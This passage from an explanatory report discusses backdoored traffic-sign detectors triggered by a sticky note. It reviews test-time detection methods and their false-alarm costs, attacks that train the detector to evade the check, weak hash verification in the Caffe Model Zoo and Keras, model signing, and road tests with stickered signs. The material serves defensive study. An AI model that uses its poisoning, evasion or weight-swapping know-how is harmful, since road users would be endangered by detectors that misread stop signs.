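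A user can also run a suspect detector and try to catch pictures containing the trigger as they arrive. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with only the detector's final output and some public pictures, without the weights or training data.

One method first blends the camera picture faintly with 30 unrelated backgrounds and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Confidence in ordinary objects depends partly on their surroundings, so a car on a road gets a higher score than a car in a volcanic crater, but confidence in a detection caused by a trigger hardly changes.

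Stop signs complicate this, because they all look alike and detectors recognise them confidently almost anywhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each suspiciously steady object with a standard picture of the class the detector assigned to it, and ignore the object if the two look similar. A plain stop sign labelled "stop" would pass. A stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign should remain under suspicion, because it doesn't look like one.

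To find triggers that hide objects, one method pastes small stop signs all over the picture. The detector normally recognises these signs wherever they are, but its confidence drops near the trigger and recovers when a pasted sign covers the trigger. A picture's final score combines both tests.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks, including all four from *BadDet*, on everyday objects and on TrojAI's synthetic pictures of traffic signs. The F1 score combines the share of triggered pictures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the traffic signs, the average F1 was 0.90 and the AUC 0.91, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for an older method designed for detectors. For the attack closest to the stop-sign case, in which the trigger changes the label of its own object, F1 was 0.957.

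The reported results don't include separate detection and false-alarm rates. If the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, an F1 of 0.957 could mean catching 96% of the triggered ones and wrongly flagging 4% of the clean ones. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, the method would then raise more than one false alarm per second. It also needs about 80 extra runs of the detector for each picture, or 2,400 per second, so a car could hardly use it on every picture.

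Detecting a triggered picture doesn't identify the sign in it, and a car that discards the picture no longer sees the stop sign. *ODPure* (2026) proposes cleaning such pictures instead, so the detector can still use them.

An attacker who knows about the check can weaken it by training the detector to behave normally when the backgrounds change. In the strongest version, the check's F1 score on the relabelling attack fell to 0.62, and the attack's success rate fell to 68%. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure for the attacker, but someone who wanted cars to misread stop signs might well accept a 68% success rate in return for a backdoor that hard to detect.

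According to the *Supplementary Material for “Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models”*, software pasted the relabelling trigger into the top left corner of each object's box. A real sticker's appearance changes more from picture to picture, so confidence in the false label might vary as much as confidence in an ordinary object, which would make the backdoor harder for the method to detect.

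### Which tools would catch the 2017 detectors?

The scanner from Cheng and colleagues seems the best choice for the targeted yellow-square detector. It looks for triggers like this one, a small patch of one colour on the object itself that links one true label to one false label. The scanner also works on Faster R-CNN. The picture check from Zhang and colleagues would plausibly also work, at least on pasted squares.

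None of these tools is certain to catch the random-target detector. Cheng and colleagues say that the patches they recover often work only 50% to 70% of the time, and that detectors without a backdoor can have natural weak spots where a patch works more than half the time. A yellow square that produced each of two wrong labels about half the time could easily be mistaken for one of these weak spots. The picture check might also miss it, because the detector could switch between the two labels as the background changed.

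Neural Cleanse and the litmus pictures have worked on German signs, but only in classifiers. The label-counting method has been tested only on everyday objects. None of these studies used real stickers on real signs. That matters more for a check on camera pictures than for a scanner, which searches the network for the response left by poisoned training. Existing defences did poorly when Doan and colleagues tested them against their own physical triggers.

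A user who can't tell whether a detector has a backdoor can still try to remove one with fine-pruning or adversarial fine-tuning, neither of which requires knowing the trigger.

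## What would have to happen for the sticker to endanger a real car?

A yellow note on a stop sign endangers people only if the car runs a poisoned network, acts on the false label and has no other reason to stop. Researchers have tested some of these conditions separately, mostly with other kinds of attack.

### Getting a poisoned network into a car

In the 2019 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues looked at how an attacker could trick someone into downloading a backdoored network. They examined two popular sources of trained networks, the Caffe Model Zoo and the library that comes with the deep-learning framework Keras.

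The Model Zoo was a wiki page listing 44 networks. Of these, 27 had a description page on GitHub, which was supposed to give the web address of the weights and their SHA-1 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A user who recomputes the hash after downloading can tell whether the file has changed. Twenty of the 27 pages gave no hash. On the page for Network in Network, a popular image classifier, the hash did not match the file. Gu and colleagues suspect that the owner had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. The page had 63 stars, but none of its 25 comments mentioned the mismatch, so users probably weren't checking. Caffe's own download script checked hashes, but it failed to run on 22 of the 27 networks.

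Keras downloaded its networks automatically and had a hash for each one, but a bug stopped the download function from checking each file against its hash. When Gu and colleagues replaced a hash with zeros, the network still loaded. They reported the bug to the Keras developers.

An attacker could exploit these gaps by breaking into the server that held the weights, or by altering the file in transit over an unencrypted connection. A hash doesn't protect against someone who can edit the wiki. Gu and colleagues point out in the 2017 preprint that such an attacker could link to a backdoored file and supply a valid hash for it.

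The audit shows that swapping a file was easy, but getting a stop-sign backdoor into a car would be much harder. The Zoo's networks were mostly for tasks such as recognising flowers or faces. Anyone building a sign detector from one would have had to retrain it, and replacing the output layers destroys the rule that turns "stop" into "speed limit". An attacker would more likely have to supply the finished detector or poison its training data. Commercial sign-recognition systems are closed, so outsiders can't tell how exposed carmakers are to either attack.

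The main change in model distribution since the audit is digital signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any format or size. The developer signs the model during training, and anyone who uses it later can check the signature. According to Google (2025), the check shows that an application is using exactly the model the developer created. NVIDIA now signs every version of the models in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a trial of automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site.

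A signature protects only users who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that checking signatures on downloaded models remains a manual step. KServe, a widely used system for running models in the cloud, loads files from ordinary cloud storage without verifying them. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so speed is not a good reason to skip verification. Developers also commonly sign only some of a model's files, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). Partial signing matters less for a backdoor of the 2017 kind, as long as the weights are among the signed files.

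Hugging Face, the main site for sharing trained networks, supports signatures but had no stated policy on them when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined it. It scans uploads for malicious code because people have found numerous harmful files there, as *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes. A backdoored sign detector needs no malicious code, so the scan would have nothing to flag.

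### From a misread frame to a missed stop

One wrong label from a poisoned detector won't necessarily make a car run a stop sign. In a typical design, the detector's output goes to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame, and then to a planner, which decides whether to brake.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, simulated this whole chain for stickers computed to hide stop signs from detectors without a backdoor. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then made a simulated car miss signs at the same rates. The most effective sticker hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, yet none of the stickers made the car cross a stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

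The stickers worked at the wrong distances. A car travelling at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph, which is 13.4 metres per second, and with hard braking of 6 m/s², that is 15 metres. Hiding the sign once the car is closer than this makes no difference, because the car should already be braking. One of the stickers left the sign visible in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker still had it when the car needed to brake.

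When Wang, Luo and colleagues recomputed the stickers for the distances that matter, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average, excluding speeds at which it also ran a plain sign. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that older sticker designs were enough to delay a simulated car's braking until it passed the sign, though its detector recognised the plain sign only 75% of the time. Distance also matters for fake stop signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), earlier fake-sign designs did worse mainly because the car recognised them too late to react.

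Most of these stickers tended to fail close up, but a yellow note is weakest from far away, where it is only a few pixels wide. A poisoned detector might therefore label the sign correctly at first, and the tracker would start to follow it.

Whether the car then loses track of the sign depends on the tracker's settings. Wang, Luo and colleagues tried one setting, from the driving software Baidu Apollo, in which the tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. In another, from a research paper, the tracker drops an object after 40 misses.

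Suppose the detector reads the sign correctly until the car is 30 metres away, and after that the note removes the true label in 78% of frames, roughly the rate for real notes with plain poisoning of DINO and YOLOv5 in the 2026 tests. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car reaches the 15-metre braking point after 22 frames. If the frames were independent, the Apollo setting would drop the sign in time on about four approaches in five. The 40-miss setting could not drop it in 22 frames. With Faster R-CNN, where plain poisoning hardly ever removed the true label, either setting would be unlikely to lose the sign. The four-in-five figure is very rough because the frames are far from independent, but the tracker clearly matters as much as the sticker.

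In some newer driving systems, one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, without a separate sign detector or tracker. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes backdoors in such systems. Its triggers are the movements of nearby vehicles, partly because pixel patterns face practical limits in real traffic.

### Stickered signs in front of four commercial cars

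Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercially available cars. They chose them from five 2023 and 2024 models by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but did not disclose which four. On the roof of a parking structure, they drove each car at 5 mph past stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs with stickers computed to hide them. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

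The study used three published methods, each against two research detectors, to compute six stickers for each type of sign. It tested every combination three times. The table shows how many of the six stickers worked and whether the car kept a sign in memory after the sign was no longer visible.

| Car | Stop signs hidden | Speed-limit signs hidden | Kept signs in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 | no such function | no |
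| 2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | yes |
| 3 | no such function | 0 of 6 | yes |
| 4 | no such function | 0 of 6 | yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), and both hid the stop sign in all three runs. For stop signs alone, the rate was 2 in 12, or about 17%. In the papers that introduced the three methods, stickers computed for one detector fooled others 51.6% of the time on average.

These stickers all targeted networks without backdoors, so the results are only indirect evidence about backdoors, and the success rate is a poor guide to how often a backdoor would work. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the car's network and relied on a sticker computed for a different network also working on the car's. A backdoor attacker has trained the car's own network to respond to the sticker. A yellow note could therefore work far more often than 6.67% of the time in a car with a poisoned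 detector.

How the cars store signs matters for both kinds of attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, whereas a tracker typically keeps an object for three seconds at most. But only two of the cars recognised stop signs, and one of those did not store them.

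With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work during the whole approach, whereas one that creates a false sign has to work only once. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability $x$ on each of $m$ stretches of road, each long enough for the car to store what it detects. The chances of hiding a real sign and of creating a false one are then

$$x^m \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-x)^m$$

For $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, these are 3% and 97%. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a more detailed version of the formula to one of the published stickers, tested on the detector it was computed for. The sticker hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, but they estimated a 6.6% chance that it would hide the sign from a car with this memory.

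The researchers suggest that memory is a major reason the stickers did so badly on real cars. Their results only partly support this, because the car without memory resisted all six stickers and the only car that any sticker fooled had memory. The formula also assumes that success on one stretch is independent of success on the next. If a yellow note always works on some signs and never on others, memory makes no difference at the signs where the note works.

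Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test attacks that make a detector mistake one sign for another, as the 2017 backdoor does. They expect the outcome to depend on whether a later reading overrides the stored one. If it doesn't, the car would probably store "stop" and keep it, because it takes the first reading from farthest away, where the sticker looks smallest. If later readings do override earlier ones, the display might alternate between the two signs or show both.

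The false speed limit itself would probably do little harm at the junction, because all three cars that read speed limits displayed a new one only after passing the sign. The danger is that the car would miss the stop sign. Backdoors that make a detector read some other sign as a stop sign, such as the latent backdoor and the fluorescent heart, should work more easily on these cars, because one misreading is enough to store a false stop.

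### Maps, other sensors and the driver

A car with a map that marks stop signs could stop at a junction even if its camera misread the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues looked for mention of such maps in the websites and manuals of 13 leading brands sold in the United States that offer sign recognition. For 12 of them, including all the brands they tested, the documents mentioned only the camera. Manuals may well leave out such details, so the cars might still use a map. The study didn't cover robotaxis.

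Radar and lidar are less help with the sign itself, because they measure distance and shape and can't detect a printed word the way a camera does. They can detect a vehicle crossing the junction, which might prevent a collision even if the car misses the sign. No published test appears to have combined a sticker backdoor with any of these sensors or with a map.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which a tracker watches for objects, such as signs, that abruptly disappear. When one does, the car runs several altered versions of its detector and combines their results. This worked well against stickers computed to fool a detector with no backdoor. It might work less well against a backdoor, because each version is the original detector with a limited change to its weights, and the backdoor could survive in all of them.

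In many cars on sale, sign recognition only assists the driver. A driver who is paying attention will still recognize a stop sign with a sticky note on it and stop. The sticker is therefore more dangerous if the car brakes for signs by itself, or if the driver has come to rely on sign recognition.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign has much simpler options than a sticker. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this objection to computed stickers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Designing such a sticker takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual network. Covering the sign with a picture of another sign, putting a bag over it or knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning. Knocking it over also works from every angle and in any light.

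They add that cars have to cope with missing or misleading signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack signs they should have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Detectors also make mistakes. In the 2017 experiment, even the network without the backdoor failed on about one in ten stop signs that had no sticker. A car that stays safe despite these problems should also have some protection against a sticker.

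The objection that an attacker could just knock the sign over is in one respect even stronger for backdoors, because the attacker has to tamper with the network before the sticker does anything. Knocking the sign over also avoids the problems that trackers and memory pose for the attacker, because the car never detects the sign.

But unlike covering a sign with a bag, tampering with the network once gives every car that runs it the same weakness. Anyone who knows the trigger can then use it at almost any stop sign, whenever they choose, with just a sticky note. The note doesn't affect drivers of other cars the way a missing sign would. They still see a stop sign, so they have little reason to report a problem.

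The note is also easy to overlook. Gu and colleagues say in a footnote to the 2017 preprint that an attacker who is free to choose the trigger could make it less noticeable than a computed sticker. Gilmer and colleagues accept, in a general discussion of attacks, that a subtle attack can be easier to deny and can be used for longer before anyone detects it. The attacker can peel the note off afterwards, though a car that records video might still have a picture of it.

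The objection is convincing if the attacker wants to cause a crash at one particular junction, since building a backdoor for that would be absurd. It is weaker if the attacker already has access to a supplier's training process and wants to target one make of car without drawing attention. That attacker still has to put a sticker on each sign, though, and might find easier ways to do harm with the same access.

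### Attacks outside research

None of the studies discussed here reports anyone using a sticker backdoor against a car in ordinary traffic. Researchers ran the road tests as experiments, and Gu and colleagues made sure no cars were nearby when they photographed their Post-it, then took it down. The malicious files on Hugging Face contained harmful code, not backdoored weights.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack. If a backdoor made a car run a stop sign, investigators would see that the detector had misread the sign, which detectors without a backdoor also do. To find the cause, they would have to notice the sticker, suspect it, and test the detector on images of the sign with and without it.
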